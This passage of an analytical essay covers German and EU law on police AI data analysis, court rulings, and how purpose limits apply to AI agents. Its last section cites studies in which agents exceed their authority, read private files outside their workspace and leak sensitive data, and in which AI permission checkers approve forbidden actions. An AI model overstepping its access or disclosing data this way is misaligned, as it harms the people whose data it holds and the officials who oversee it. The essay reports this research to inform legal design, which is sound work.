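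The detectives' union BDK cites the case of Daniela Klette, a former Red Army Faction terrorist who had been in hiding for decades. According to the union, journalists obtained the decisive lead with commercial software that the police may use only to a limited extent. Detectives understandably resent this, but the obstacle was that the police lacked a statute for automated face searches. Even a strict threshold would have allowed them to search for Klette, because she was a named fugitive wanted for serious crimes.

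In the explanation of the bill published by the Bundestag, the government also cites violent attacks by lone offenders and the growing influence of criminal groups, and concludes that the police need technological tools, including AI. The Bundesregierung's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Stärkung digitaler Ermittlungsbefugnisse zur Abwehr von Gefahren* (2026), a companion bill on terrorism, went to the upper house as especially urgent. A broader argument is that criminals and hostile states can use AI agents without a statute, a threshold or written reasons, so police who need all three will fall behind.

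Criminals have never needed warrants either, and that alone has not been a reason to abolish warrants. The argument is stronger where AI shortens the time between planning a crime and committing it, since officers might then have only hours between learning the first specific facts and the attack. That would justify faster approval, for example by a judge on call, and software that can start as soon as those facts are available, but not searching without them. Much of the defence against AI-assisted crime, such as fixing vulnerable computer systems, doesn't require analysing residents' police records.

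### What the police have shown so far

Hesse has used its platform since 2017 and so has had the most time to collect evidence. In October 2022 the state's interior minister described one prevented attack in an answer to questions from a member of parliament (Hessischer Landtag, *Nutzung hessenDATA durch Behörden und Dienststellen außerhalb der hessischen Polizei*, 2022). The police suspected a 17-year-old from Eschwege of preparing an Islamist attack. The software quickly sorted a mass of unstructured data, which strengthened the suspicion enough for search and arrest warrants.

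If the account is accurate, the software may well have saved lives. But the account is poor evidence against the thresholds, because the analysis confirmed a suspicion against a particular person, and an identifiable danger requires facts of that kind. The minister also gave no figure for how often the software helps, and no comparison with what detectives would have found without it.

The same answer cites the murder of the politician Walter Lübcke and the racist attack in Hanau as reasons for equipping the police with modern technology. Both happened in Hesse, in 2019 and 2020, when the police already had the platform. Neither two failures nor one success is enough to show whether the platform works.

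The police of North Rhine-Westphalia call their system a "very suitable instrument" in a government paper published by the Landtag NRW, but they are assessing a tool they use themselves. The paper adds that the state's law forbids data mining, so good results there would be weak evidence about an agent that searches freely. Bavaria had the research institute Fraunhofer SIT review the source code of its planned system. Such a review can find security holes, but it can't show whether the software prevents crimes.

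No German state appears to have published a comparison of police work with and without these platforms. Haverkamp (2009) had already asked, in *Präventive Rasterfahnung*, whether preventive profiling was as effective and indispensable as its supporters believed.

This gap gives critics a strong reply. Nobody can judge whether the software is necessary without knowing how well it works compared with milder options, such as extra analysts or a better shared index. The 2006 majority also held that the facts required for a search must be proportionate to its prospects of success. On that reasoning, police who can't show that a tool works should need stronger facts to use it. The argument for deferring to parliament's assessment of the facts is also more convincing when parliament has gathered evidence.

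But the courts' leniency about evidence has also helped the critics. The 2006 majority assumed that people who expect surveillance will change their behaviour, and Haas could reasonably ask what evidence they had for this.

### What a sound evaluation would need

For ordinary crime, a state could run an experiment. It could randomly assign burglary series to detectives who use the platform or to detectives who don't, and compare how many each group solves within six months. If detectives usually solve 20% and the software raises that to 25%, the evaluators would need roughly 1,100 cases in each group to have the conventional 80% chance of detecting the difference, with a 5% false-positive rate. A large state whose police used the software as often as Hesse's might collect enough cases fairly quickly. The experiment should exclude cases in which someone's life is in danger.

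Prevented terrorist attacks are too rare for this method. Evaluators could instead restore the police files as they stood three months before a known attack, run the software, and see whether the attacker appears on its list and how many other people do. They would also have to run the test on dates that no attack followed, or they might reward a program that raises the alarm every day. The results could still overstate how well the software works if the developers had designed it with those attacks in mind.

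Neither test alone would show that the thresholds are too strict, because software can be useful even if a lower threshold adds nothing. Evaluators would also have to record what officers knew when they began each analysis. For example, an independent team could randomly select 300 of Hesse's precautionary analyses, which did not require a danger, and check how many produced a lead that stopped a serious crime, how many of those leads the police would have found anyway, and how many innocent people they investigated. If 5% of the sample proved useful, the true share would probably lie between about 2.5% and 7.5%. The police could then use these figures to argue that waiting for an identifiable danger would have been too late in a certain share of cases.

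North Rhine-Westphalia has already required evaluations of other police powers. When its parliament allowed preventive phone surveillance and electronic tags, it required a report on their effects by the end of 2022 and set the powers to expire a year later unless it renewed them, according to a letter from the Ministerium des Innern NRW. LKA NRW's *Evaluation der §§ 20c und 34c PolG NRW* (2023) drew on documents and a search of the police case system. The evaluators worked for the state's criminal police office, so they were judging their own organisation's powers. A parliament wanting to test a lower threshold for data analysis could set a similar expiry date and give the evaluation to someone outside the police.

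## Do legislatures keep to the limits courts set?

On the day of the 2023 judgment on police data analysis, Bavaria's interior minister promised to follow the Court's conditions. About a year and a half later, Bavaria had a law that let its police analyse data on a Palantir platform. Supporters of the Court can say that its conditions shaped the law, while sceptics can say that the judges had shown Bavaria how to grant the power in a way they would uphold, as they had shown other governments in dozens of earlier rulings.

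If court rulings restrain the state, later laws would be narrower than the ones judges rejected, and some parliaments would pass no law at all. If parliaments instead use the rulings as a guide to drafting, more of them would pass such laws, each written as close as possible to the limit the judges set. Both can happen at once. If a ruling halves what the police may do in each state but three times as many states pass a law, there is still more surveillance overall.

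### The state laws since 2023

When the Court ruled in February 2023, Hesse, Hamburg and North Rhine-Westphalia, where about 26 million people live, had laws on automated data analysis. Bavaria and Baden-Württemberg have since adopted such laws, which brings the total to about 51 million people, or 60% of Germany's population. Saxony-Anhalt had a draft law by May 2025.

The judgment can't be the only cause, because Bavaria had already signed a contract with Palantir in 2022. But some people read it as a call to legislate. After the judgment, Dirk Peglow, who chairs the detectives' union BDK, asked state interior ministers to pass constitutional rules as quickly as possible. He said waiting was no longer an excuse for leaving officers to work as they had 20 years earlier.

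The judgment requires parliament itself to set the essential limits. The table shows where each state has followed the judgment and where critics say it has not.

| State | Legislation | Follows the judgment | Departs from it, or is in dispute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hesse | New provision in summer 2023 | Parliament replaced the old law before the Court's deadline | Access and methods: critics say the police still write essential rules themselves |
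| Hamburg | New provision to replace the one the Court declared void | The police had no such power until parliament acted again | Datasets: no conditions or time limits for keeping data in the pool |
| North Rhine-Westphalia | Law of 2022, extensively rewritten in late 2025 | Methods: the state government says the law forbids data mining | The old wording stayed in force for almost three years after the judgment |
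| Bavaria | New provision in August 2024 | The police now have an express legal basis | Datasets and clarity: the analysis covers uninvolved people, and the law relies on references to other statutes |
| Baden-Württemberg | New provision in November 2025 | Parliament acted before the police started using the platform | Datasets: the law joins police files that were previously separate |

Hesse took about five months to replace its law. The Court had set a deadline after which the police would have lost the power altogether. North Rhine-Westphalia used the same Palantir software but had no deadline, because the judgment dealt only with the laws of Hesse and Hamburg. Its parliament took almost three years, although the judges' reasoning applied there too. Legislators seem to have responded faster to the threat of losing a power than to the Court's reasoning.

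North Rhine-Westphalia rewrote its law while a complaint against the old version was pending. According to Gesellschaft für Freiheitsrechte's *Information and resources on automated data analysis*, the group filed the complaint in October 2022, and the Court declined to hear it in February 2026, after the amendment. The police may still use the software. The rewrite could be a sign of deterrence, because the state acted before any judge ordered it to, or a way to avoid a ruling, because the Court never decided whether the old power was lawful even though the police had used it for years.

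Bavaria and Baden-Württemberg bought data analysis platforms for their police before passing laws to authorise their use. The Bavarian police used their platform for at least a year without a legal basis, according to Gesellschaft für Freiheitsrechte. Baden-Württemberg's interior ministry signed its contract in March 2025, eight months before parliament passed the law. The first aim stated in the draft, Baden-Württemberg's *Gesetz zur Einführung einer automatisierten Datenanalyse und zur Änderung weiterer polizeirechtlicher Vorschriften* (2025), was to create a legal basis for merging unconnected police data on one analysis platform. Once the state has committed to paying for the software, members of parliament have a reason to write a law that fits it.

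### The complaints now before the Court

Two complaints against the newer laws are pending. Gesellschaft für Freiheitsrechte challenged Hesse's 2023 provision in June 2024, arguing that the legislature left essential rules to the police instead of setting clear limits. If that is right, Hesse has repeated a fault of its first law, under which the police also restrained themselves more than the statute required. The Court has since served the complaint on the other parties.

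Gesellschaft für Freiheitsrechte (2025) challenged the Bavarian law in July 2025 with support from the Chaos Computer Club, an association of hackers. In its complaint, the group tests the law against the requirements that parliament decide the essentials and that laws be clear. It also examines the law's references to other statutes, including those of other legislatures. When another legislature amends one of those statutes, it can change a power under the state law without a vote in the state parliament. Suppose a state law lets the police run an analysis to prevent any crime on a federal list. If the Bundestag, the federal parliament, adds ten crimes to the list, the state's police may run analyses for those crimes too, and a resident who reads only the state law won't notice.

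Botta argues that the permanent data pool is itself a serious interference. If he is right, every law in the table is affected. He writes that lawyers have so far argued almost entirely about the analysis and the conditions for it, and he finds no limits on entry or storage in any existing or planned federal or state provision. A woman who reported a stolen bicycle could therefore remain in the pool indefinitely, even if no officer ever ran a search that included her.

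A state could reply that the police already hold her report lawfully in another system, and that the pool adds little if it deletes the report whenever the original system does. This reply works only if the law requires the pool to make those deletions and it does so in practice. If the Court agrees with Botta, the states will have to rewrite even laws with a strict threshold. Governments that relied on the 2023 judgment to draft their laws would then have missed a requirement that the judgment did not state.

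### Repair laws that add new powers

Germany's counter-terrorism database is the clearest example of the pattern sceptics describe. Parliament created it in 2006 so that police and intelligence services could share information on terrorism suspects. In 2013 the Federal Constitutional Court approved its basic structure but rejected many individual provisions. Humanistische Union's *Was Karlsruhe nicht verbietet, macht Berlin nur dreister* calls this a well-practised waltz step of "yes, however". The title means that whatever the Court in Karlsruhe does not forbid only makes Berlin bolder.

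In December 2014, Parliament passed a law to correct the faults the Court had found in 2013. The same law added a power to mine the database, which the Court had not been asked to review in 2013. In 2020, the Court struck down part of that power as unconstitutional.

The law on the Federal Criminal Police Office has also failed constitutional review twice. Arzt (2025) told the Bundestag in *Stellungnahme zu den Gesetzentwürfen der Fraktionen der CSU/CSU und SPD* that the Court had found large parts of the law unconstitutional in April 2016 and further parts in October 2024. Parliament had completely rewritten the law after the first judgment in order to implement it. In 2024 the judges objected, among other things, to the conditions for secretly watching a suspect's contacts, a subject they had already dealt with in 2016.

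Parliament's 2017 rewrite adopted the test of hypothetical re-collection and many of the safeguards the first judgment required, and the second complaint concerned far fewer provisions. The law was much closer to complying with the constitution but still exceeded constitutional limits in places.

### Three federal projects in 2026

The federal government pursued three separate projects in 2026 that involve AI and surveillance. Two have passed the Bundestag.

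| Project | Status | AI powers |
|---|---|---|
| Federal Police Act | Passed by the Bundestag on 25 September 2026; approved by the upper house | Automated analysis of video; live face recognition in special cases |
| Package on digital investigations | Three bills; expert hearing on 21 September 2026; still at the planning stage on 20 October | Automated data analysis; face searches on the internet |
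| Intelligence reform | Passed by the Bundestag on 13 November 2026 | Biometric internet searches and other AI powers for the intelligence services |

The Federal Police guard railways, borders and airports, and most of the law governing them dated from 1994. Attempts to reform it failed in the upper house in 2021 and again when the governing coalition collapsed in 2024, according to Schwarzwälder Bote's *Reform des Bundespolizeigesetzes*. In July 2026 the Bundestag voted for the reform but did not establish whether the required absolute majority of members had agreed. It voted again, and 322 members were in favour, six more than necessary, with 134 against and 118 abstaining, according to abgeordnetenwatch's *Modernisierung des Bundespolizeigesetzes*. Rhein-Zeitung's *Neue Befugnisse für Bundespolizei* (2026) reported that the upper house also agreed this time.

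One purpose of the Act was to implement requirements of the Constitutional Court. It also lets the Federal Police intercept communications, use drones and locate mobile phones. The Bundestag's interior committee then added the AI powers. Software may now search camera footage for weapons, conspicuous movements and other possible dangers. taz's *Bundestag beschließt Live-Gesichtserkennung* (2026) reports that live face recognition covers stations and other places the force polices. The police may use it for purposes such as averting an urgent danger to life or finding certain missing people, but they generally need a judge's order.

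These purposes closely resemble the exceptions to the ban on live identification in the EU's AI Act. The ban does not give any police force the power to use the technology, so a state that wants to use an exception has to write its own law. German legislators did so, using the exceptions as a guide to drafting. The ban still had an effect, because the Federal Police may not scan every traveller's face to look for pickpockets.

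#### The package on data analysis and face searches

The second project would give the Federal Criminal Police Office and the Federal Police the kind of data analysis the Court reviewed in 2023. A separate bill on criminal procedure, the Bundesregierung's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Änderung der Strafprozessordnung*, would let investigators analyse data across criminal cases and compare faces with public images from the internet. The federal migration office would also be allowed to identify asylum seekers by their faces. In *Gemeinsame Stellungnahme im Rahmen der Verbändebeteiligung zu den Gesetzentwürfen* (2026), several associations list 13 provisions in four statutes the package would affect.

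These plans have continued despite the breakup of a coalition. The Bundestag's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Verbesserung der Terrorismusbekämpfung*, a bill from September 2024, already included both data analysis and face searches. According to Köver, the first package followed several terrorist attacks and failed in the upper house, and the coalition then broke up. Another bill from the same parliament, the Bundestag's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Stärkung der polizeilichen Befugnisse*, kept both powers and also authorized the government to regulate them further by ordinance. Under the 2023 judgment, this addition is lawful only if the statute itself contains the essential limits.

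In April 2026, Germany's data protection authorities objected to the new package in a joint statement, Datenschutzkonferenz's *Geplante digitale Ermittlungsbefugnisse gehen zu weit* (2026), which called the planned powers incompatible with the constitutional requirements. Gesellschaft für Freiheitsrechte (2026) considered most of the ministry's drafts unconstitutional. Some of the criticism at the September hearing amounted to complete rejection, according to the Bundestag's *Geteiltes Echo zur Stärkung digitaler Ermittlungsbefugnisse* (2026).

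Self-learning systems were already contentious in an earlier draft. Gesellschaft für Informatik (2025), the German computer scientists' society, discussed the draft's provisions on using personal data to train analysis systems, including self-learning ones. A law that permits such systems only when there is an identifiable danger does not automatically violate the 2023 judgment. But the Court left the drafters without guidance on which safeguards such a law needs.

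The argument about face searches shows how a government can read old rulings as support for a new power. According to Köver, the government says the Court's decisions on video surveillance and number plates can be applied to face searches on the internet, but the law professor Markus Löffelmann told the committee that they cannot. A number-plate camera compares passing cars with a police list, while a face search can reach photographs from a birthday party or a demonstration that others may have posted without the knowledge of the person shown.

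The AI Act's ban on building face databases by untargeted scraping has met a similar response. The vice-president of the Federal Criminal Police Office saw an advantage in using an outside provider such as PimEyes, because the police would not have to collect and store the pictures themselves. Köver objects that these providers violate the same ban. An expert opinion for the campaign group AlgorithmWatch and the Bundestag's own research service both concluded that such searches are impossible without a database. If they are right, the police would follow the wording of the ban while paying a company to do what the ban forbids.

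The package was still not law in October. On the 20th, the Bundestag's *Befugnisse zur automatisierten Datenanalyse* (2026), a notice about how the government intended to protect the core of private life, described the data analysis powers as planned.

#### The intelligence reform

The third project concerns the domestic intelligence service, the BfV, and the foreign intelligence service, the BND. The Bundestag passed it by 308 votes to 190, with 71 abstentions. According to the Bundestag's *Gesetzentwurf zur Reform des Nachrichtendienstrechts* (2026), the reform is meant to strengthen both services and implement requirements of the Constitutional Court. In October 2024 the Court had given parliament until the end of 2026 to repair the rules on intercepting international communications to detect cyberattacks. The deadline made a bill necessary, and the government used that bill to propose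 far more than the repair.

In *Anything goes in der „Zeitenwende“?*, Buchheim and Harnisch (2026) examine the AI powers in the reform. They argue that its drafters treated a sense of urgency as if it released them from many established requirements for responsible state decisions. The law also restrains the two services differently, which they find hard to understand because they think the domestic service should be under stricter control.

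The Greens, in opposition, made a similar distinction, supporting the new law on the foreign service and its oversight body but not the one on the domestic service. Their speaker, Konstantin von Notz, objected to biometric internet searches "without relevant thresholds" and predicted serious problems in the Constitutional Court. If von Notz is right about the thresholds, allowing these searches clearly departs from the Court's approach, because the service could identify almost anyone from a photograph regardless of how much it knew beforehand.

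A few days before the vote, the governing parties agreed on an amendment of almost 100 pages that made some concessions, according to *An welchen Stellen Union und SPD die Geheimdienstreform ausbauen* (Leisegang and Biselli, 2026). The government had wanted to give the domestic intelligence service access to all the Federal Police's video surveillance. The amendment limits that access to particular installations and bars the service from using the Federal Police's own biometric recognition. It also improves protection for professions bound to secrecy and slightly strengthens oversight.

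The same amendment expanded the domestic service's work to organised crime that supports anti-constitutional activities. Leisegang and Biselli note that, according to the amendment's explanation, experience that certain criminal structures tend to provide such support may be enough. In 2016 the Court refused to accept general experience as grounds for covert police surveillance. Intelligence services work under different thresholds, and a new task does not by itself authorise every method. But if the service used such experience to select people for intrusive surveillance, it would come close to what the Court rejected.

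Parliament did consider one kind of misuse. The reform lets the federal service restrict its cooperation with state services, and it came when many people feared that the far-right AfD might soon govern Saxony-Anhalt and gain access to shared intelligence files. The AfD said the law was aimed at it. Legislators can evidently imagine how a government they distrust might use a power. This safeguard protects the files from such a government, but does little for the people recorded in them if the federal service itself goes too far.

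### Dutch partnerships after SyRI

The Dutch government did not appeal the SyRI judgment of February 2020, and it gave up the system. Less than three months later it sent parliament a broader data-sharing bill, which critics called "Super SyRI" and which it had been preparing since before the ruling. The bill provided a legal basis for four partnerships in which public bodies combine data on financial crime, unexplained wealth, organised crime, and people who need both care and supervision.

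The lower house approved the bill in December 2020. A year later, the data protection authority urged the Senate to reject it, but the Senate passed it in 2024 and it came into force in 2025. The partnerships must explain the logic of their automated analysis to the public, with exceptions, and undergo privacy audits. These rules address the secrecy and lack of independent review that the judges in The Hague had criticised.

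One system is no longer in use, and a statute with better safeguards now covers several others. The ruling clearly influenced the Dutch government's bill, but it didn't persuade the government to combine less data, which the judges hadn't asked it to do.

### The passenger-data ruling in the member states

In June 2022, the Court of Justice of the European Union reinterpreted the passenger-data directive without changing its text, and each member state had to compare its own law with the new interpretation. That December, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national data protection authorities, considered it likely that many states, if not most, were not fully complying. In March 2025, the Board was still issuing guidance on how to adapt national laws.

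In Belgium, where the case began, the Constitutional Court applied the ruling 16 months later, in October 2023, and annulled parts of the Belgian law. In Germany, an administrative court in Wiesbaden found just six months after the ruling that the Federal Criminal Police Office had processed passenger data unlawfully. EU law takes precedence over national statutes, so an ordinary court can refuse to apply a conflicting provision without waiting for parliament or a constitutional court. This helps the person who sues, but an authority may continue to treat other passengers as before.

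The EU's own legislators made fuller use of the judgment, accepting its limit and creating a new duty to supply data that fits within it. A regulation adopted around the turn of 2025 requires airlines to send passport data on flights into and out of the EU and on selected flights within it. The selection follows the judges' rule that states may not screen all internal flights unless there is a sufficient terrorist threat.

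### How long an unlawful power lasts

A parliament that exceeds its limits may benefit from doing so for years. The table shows the time from when a law was passed or took effect to the ruling against it, and then to the law's repair.

| Law | Time until the ruling | Time until the repair |
|---|---|---|
| German counter-terrorism database (2006) | 6 years 4 months | 20 months |
| Mining of that database (2014) | 5 years 11 months | None needed for the part declared void |
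| Federal Criminal Police Office powers (2009) | 7 years 3 months | 14 months to pass a new law, 25 for it to take effect |
| Federal Criminal Police Office Act (2017) | 7 years 4 months | 8 months until repair bills were before parliament |
| Hesse (2018) | About 4½ years | About 5 months |
| Hamburg (2019) | 3 years 2 months | The Court declared the provision void at once |
| Dutch SyRI rules (2014) | 6 years 1 month | The government abandoned the system |
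| EU passenger-data directive (2016) | 6 years 2 months | Varies by member state |

The median wait for a ruling is just over six years, much longer than most of the repairs took. A minister who introduces a broad power will often have left office by the time the judges reject it. The Court can't fine a parliament, and it often leaves an unconstitutional law in force for a while so that the police don't suddenly lose a useful tool. A government therefore risks little by seeking too broad a power, beyond embarrassment and having to legislate again.

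The delay matters more with AI because the software can change several times while a case is pending. A law might let a police force run fixed searches, and three years later the force might add an AI agent under the same open-ended wording. The Court would consider the agent when it decided the case, but by then the police might have used it for another three years.

The table is poor evidence of how often legislatures disobey, since it contains only laws that lost in court. It leaves out laws that survived a challenge, laws nobody challenged, and bills that a ministry's lawyers stopped because they expected to lose. Most of the deterrent effect would be in that last group, but those bills rarely leave a public record. The spread of analysis laws since 2023 also does not prove that the judgment encouraged them, because the software was improving too and police forces had wanted it for years.

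Researchers could investigate this by comparing ministries' internal drafts from before the judgment with the bills they later published. If the drafts allowed more data or weaker thresholds, and notes in the files cited the judgment as the reason for the change, that would be good evidence of restraint. Researchers could also compare powers the Court had reviewed with similar ones it had not. North Rhine-Westphalia's long wait suggests that parliaments are much less careful about a limit when the judgment names another state.

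Courts can reduce the delay by imposing conditions immediately, as the German judges did in Hesse. Review before a law takes effect, as in France, avoids the delay, so the French intelligence services never got to use the 2025 provision on complete web addresses. But a court that reviews a law this early has to rely on the law's wording and on predictions about how it will be used.

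## Can purpose limits hold when an agent chooses its own steps?

Even a parliament that follows the courts closely can limit only what it can describe. The German rules on reusing and analysing data assume a defined dataset, a stated purpose, a method the authority knows in advance, and a moment at which the measure begins. A number-plate lookup meets all four assumptions. An AI agent chooses its own steps, so the authority may not be able to describe the search until it is over.

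### Where agents strain the rules

A law can list the files an agent may open, but the agent also collects material as it works, such as web pages, replies from other offices and its own notes. After an hour, much of the material it uses may not be on the law's list.

The purpose becomes vague because agents divide their work into smaller goals. When an official tells an agent to check a claim, for example, the agent may try to find out who lives at an address. Each goal can look like a sensible part of the one before, even when the last has nothing to do with the claim. The method is just as hard to specify in advance, because the same instruction can lead to different searches on different days.

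The starting moment matters because the police have to meet an intervention threshold only once, by showing the necessary facts before they run the analysis. During an agent's run, one result can set off what is in substance a new search, and nobody checks whether the facts justify it. When an agent checks every claim as it arrives, no threshold is applied at all, because no official has decided to look into anyone in particular.

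### A housing-benefit claim

Suppose a German city uses an agent to check claims for housing benefit. A woman applies and uploads her lease, her bank statements and the sublease for one of her rooms. The agent's task is to work out how much benefit she should get.

| Step | What the agent does or would do next | Rule that applies | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Compares the rent on the form with the lease | Original purpose | Continue |
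| 2 | Finds €350 a month from a lodger in the bank statements | Original purpose, because a lodger's rent can reduce the benefit | Continue |
| 3 | Opens the lodger's contract to confirm the amount, and finds a copy of his passport with a visa that ran out eight months ago | Original purpose for the rent; the visa is a chance find | Use the rent and leave the visa alone |
| 4 | Looks the lodger up in the Central Register of Foreigners | New purpose | Stop before the query |
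| 5 | Searches the web for his employer | New purpose | Stop |
| 6 | Reports him to the immigration authority | New purpose and new authority | An official must decide |

The visa may point to an offence, because staying in Germany without permission can be a crime. But it does not prove one, since the lodger may have applied for an extension in time. An agent built to be thorough would try to find out whether the lodger had applied.

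Continued use requires the same authority, the same task and the same protected interests. The housing office is still the same authority at step 4, but its task is to pay the right amount of benefit. The lodger's rent counts whether or not he may live in Germany, so nothing in the register can change the amount. A workable test for every step may be whether the answer could affect the decision on the claim. The same kind of search might have been required if the visa had been the claimant's own, because her entitlement can depend on her right to live in Germany.

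Using the information for a new purpose requires one statute that lets the housing office pass it on and another that lets the immigration authority receive it. Germany's Residence Act requires many public offices to report unlawful residence that they learn of through their own work, although separate rules protect data on social benefits. This duty covers what officials come across and does not authorize them to look for more. A clerk with forty claims a week will seldom study the passport copy behind a lodger's contract, but an agent reads every page of every claim, so a rule written for chance discoveries would produce a steady flow of reports.

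The courts developed hypothetical re-collection for data from intrusive measures such as phone taps. Requiring a claimant's bank statements is less intrusive, though she can hardly refuse to hand them over. If a court applied the test by analogy, it would ask whether immigration officials could lawfully obtain the same material themselves. They could ask the lodger for his passport, so the visa date would pass the test. They could hardly demand a year of his landlady's bank statements because his visa might have expired. Any report to them would therefore have to leave out what the office knows only from the statements, such as how long he has been paying rent. An agent that has merged the whole file into one summary may no longer be able to tell which facts those are.

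The agent has to stop before step 4 and ask the housing official, who is already allowed to read the file, to decide whether the lodger's status has any bearing on the claim. It should not ask the immigration authority, because even a neutral query would reveal that the housing office had come across this man. If his status has no bearing on the claim, only an official with statutory authority may decide whether to report him. If that official does, the immigration authority decides whether to investigate. Parliament must have settled beforehand whether such reports are allowed.

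### How long agents work alone

An official is less likely to be present at step 4 as agents take on longer jobs. METR, a research group that tests AI models, measures a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled human would need for tasks the model completes half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on new, harder tasks, compared with about one hour in March 2025. Horizons now double about every 3.6 months, or increase tenfold in a year.

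A time horizon describes the size of a task, and an agent may finish the task much faster than a person would. The tasks are also mostly software problems whose answers a computer can check. Models did worse where success depended on judgement, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). METR's staff asked models to design new tests for AI systems and considered none of the results useful. Deciding whether a search still serves its purpose also takes judgement, though of a very different kind.

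Work inside companies seems harder for agents than METR's tasks. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares estimates based on METR's chart with figures from OpenAI and Google about their own work. For tasks that models complete 80% of the time, the estimates were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. This gap is a serious objection to forecasts of fully automated offices, but it matters less for purpose limitation, because the agent in the housing office needed only four steps to reach the register.

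### Instructions and access rights

The city can keep its agent out of the register by withholding credentials, whatever the model infers about the lodger. It can also give the agent broad access and instruct it to use the data only for housing claims, but then the limit depends on whether the model follows that instruction.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, tested agents that were restricted only by instructions and could still technically take the forbidden actions. They developed 286 tasks, in areas such as office work, finance and healthcare, from 44 documented cases in which an agent had exceeded its authority. In 6,864 runs with four models, the agents exceeded their authority 19.2% of the time. The rate ranged from 10.5% to 26.6% depending on the combination of model, settings and surrounding software. In one run, a user wanted this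 quarter's target figure from the agent's own workspace, but the agent searched folders outside the workspace and read a private finance file.

Agents overstepped at nearly the same rate with low reasoning effort (19.3%) as with high effort (19.1%). In matched pairs of tasks, they overstepped more often under the ordinary pressures of a job (23.5% of runs) than when the material contained a hidden malicious instruction (17.6%). Agents that consulted the user before finishing overstepped in 14.0% of runs, compared with 21.6% for the rest. The study doesn't establish that consulting the user caused the difference, but the result fits the courts' preference for human decisions between steps.

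The tasks were developed from known failures, so 19.2% is not an estimate for routine office work. Other features of the test could make agents look better than they are. Zhang and colleagues counted only the breaches they had defined in advance, and each run had a five-minute deadline, which is very short for agents that can take on a day's work. Existing privacy tests don't cover extended work either. *PrivacyFlow* (2026) compared them and found none that follows a single agent through a series of tasks in a changing environment, which is how a housing office would use one.

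The most encouraging result comes from Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*. They gave three coding agents 128 software maintenance tasks each, such as deleting old files. With ordinary requests, the agents made changes outside the permitted scope in 13, 54 and 24 of the tasks. Of the 143 forbidden actions the agents proposed, 132 broke a rule that nobody had told them, for instance that they could delete only the user's own files. When the researchers added the missing rules and ran every task again, the agents proposed no forbidden actions in 384 runs.

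With no breaches in 384 runs, the true breach rate for such tasks is probably below about 0.8%. The agents also did better work, with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, leaving 94% of the tasks in the correct final state, up from 25%. But the rules were complete because the researchers had taken them from the benchmark's answer key, and a real authority has no such key. All the tasks concerned software maintenance, and nobody was trying to mislead the agents.

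The large difference between the two studies is probably due in large part to how precisely people had stated the limits. Yang and colleagues named the environment, the owner and usually the project, which left little to interpret. A statute can be similarly specific by allowing access only to the claimant's documents and two named registers. A limit such as "only what matters to the claim" is much harder to follow because someone has to apply it to every page. The research therefore supports detailed statutes more than general instructions to respect the purpose.

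The wording of the request also mattered. The agents proposed something forbidden in at most 3% of requests when users named the exact object to be changed, but when users described a broad range of objects, two of the agents did so in 31% of requests and the third in 75%. German law likewise treats a search that starts from a named person as less severe than an open one, though for legal rather than technical reasons.

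Yang and colleagues also examined the separate AI models that some products use to approve or block an agent's actions. Even with complete rules, these checkers let through 8% to 26% of the forbidden actions. In one run, the checker for OpenAI's Codex rated 30 medium-risk actions as poorly authorised but still approved 16 of them. The reasons it gave were nearly always that the effects were small or reversible. In effect, it applied a balancing test to actions that the rule prohibited outright.

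Some checkers failed because they had too little information. In the same test run across several models, with complete rules, checkers approved 60% of forbidden job cancellations when they were shown only the commands, but 4% when they could also read the agent's earlier search results. Similarly, if a housing agent tries to open record 48213, a checker that is shown only the number can't tell whether the record belongs to the claimant or her lodger.

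Access rights avoid these errors if the agent can't get around them, but they apply to whole files and databases. They can keep an agent out of the register, yet they can't stop it from seeing a visa in a contract it has to read for the rent. The city could have someone black out passport copies beforehand, though that would use up some of the time the agent was supposed to save. A sensible design would use access rights for every boundary between databases and rely on instructions only for boundaries within a document.

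### Passing on more than the task requires

Permission to read something does not include permission to send it to someone else. *The Claws in Plain Sight* (2026), a study of how agents disclose data through the tools they use, applies this principle by counting any use of data for an incompatible purpose as a privacy violation. For example, a customer's address may be appropriate to share for a delivery but not in a request for product support.

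Agents often fail to make this distinction when nobody explains it to them. *AgentCIScope* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 agents on 936 tasks in applications such as email and calendars. In one task, a recruiter asked for an update on a job candidate, and the agent sent the hiring manager a sensitive record from the candidate's background check. Depending on the agent, between 32.5% and 94.4% of tasks led to an inappropriate disclosure. These rates are high partly because the researchers kept only tasks on which another agent had already leaked something, and did not show the agents the privacy rules.

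The leak rates for each type of data are more informative than the overall rate. On average, agents disclosed 17.1% of the protected credit-card details and 29.4% of the social security numbers, but 76.5% of the booking details and 84.7% of the personal preferences. They withheld most of the data that is widely recognised as sensitive and disclosed most of the rest. Germany's 1983 census judgment rejected this distinction, holding that no personal data are insignificant once computers can link them.

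The leak rate also depended on the surrounding software. Claude Opus 5 leaked in 32.5% of tasks in one agent framework and 43.6% in another, so an authority that tests a model in one framework can't assume the result will hold in a different one.

Guo and colleagues also ran each task five times. If the runs were independent, the most careful agent would leak at least once in

1 − (1 − 0.325)^5 ≈ 86%

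of the tasks. The actual figure was 46%, so the agent must have failed on some tasks repeatedly and on others hardly ever. This is useful to know for a housing office, which does the same sort of check all day. It could find many of the recurring failures by testing an agent on old claims before using it on new ones.

Instructions to protect privacy stop most of the obvious leaks. In *InferPriv*, Huang, Fu and colleagues (2026) gave five models notes about an invented user, including signs of something private such as an illness, and had them answer routine messages about travel and meals. When told to protect privacy, three of the models named the secret in fewer than 1% of cases, even counting five replies to each message. But a separate model that read only the messages and replies could still work out the secret within three guesses in 16% to 25% of cases, excluding guesses it would have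 got right without any clue. In a typical case, the reply never mentioned diabetes but asked for a low-sugar breakfast and a fridge for medical supplies.

The purpose labels that German law relies on can't easily prevent this, because a label on a medical record does not carry over to a request for a fridge based on that record. Restricting the form of the answer would probably work better. If the housing agent can return only an amount and a list of missing documents from a fixed menu, it can reveal little else.

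### Identifying people from harmless data

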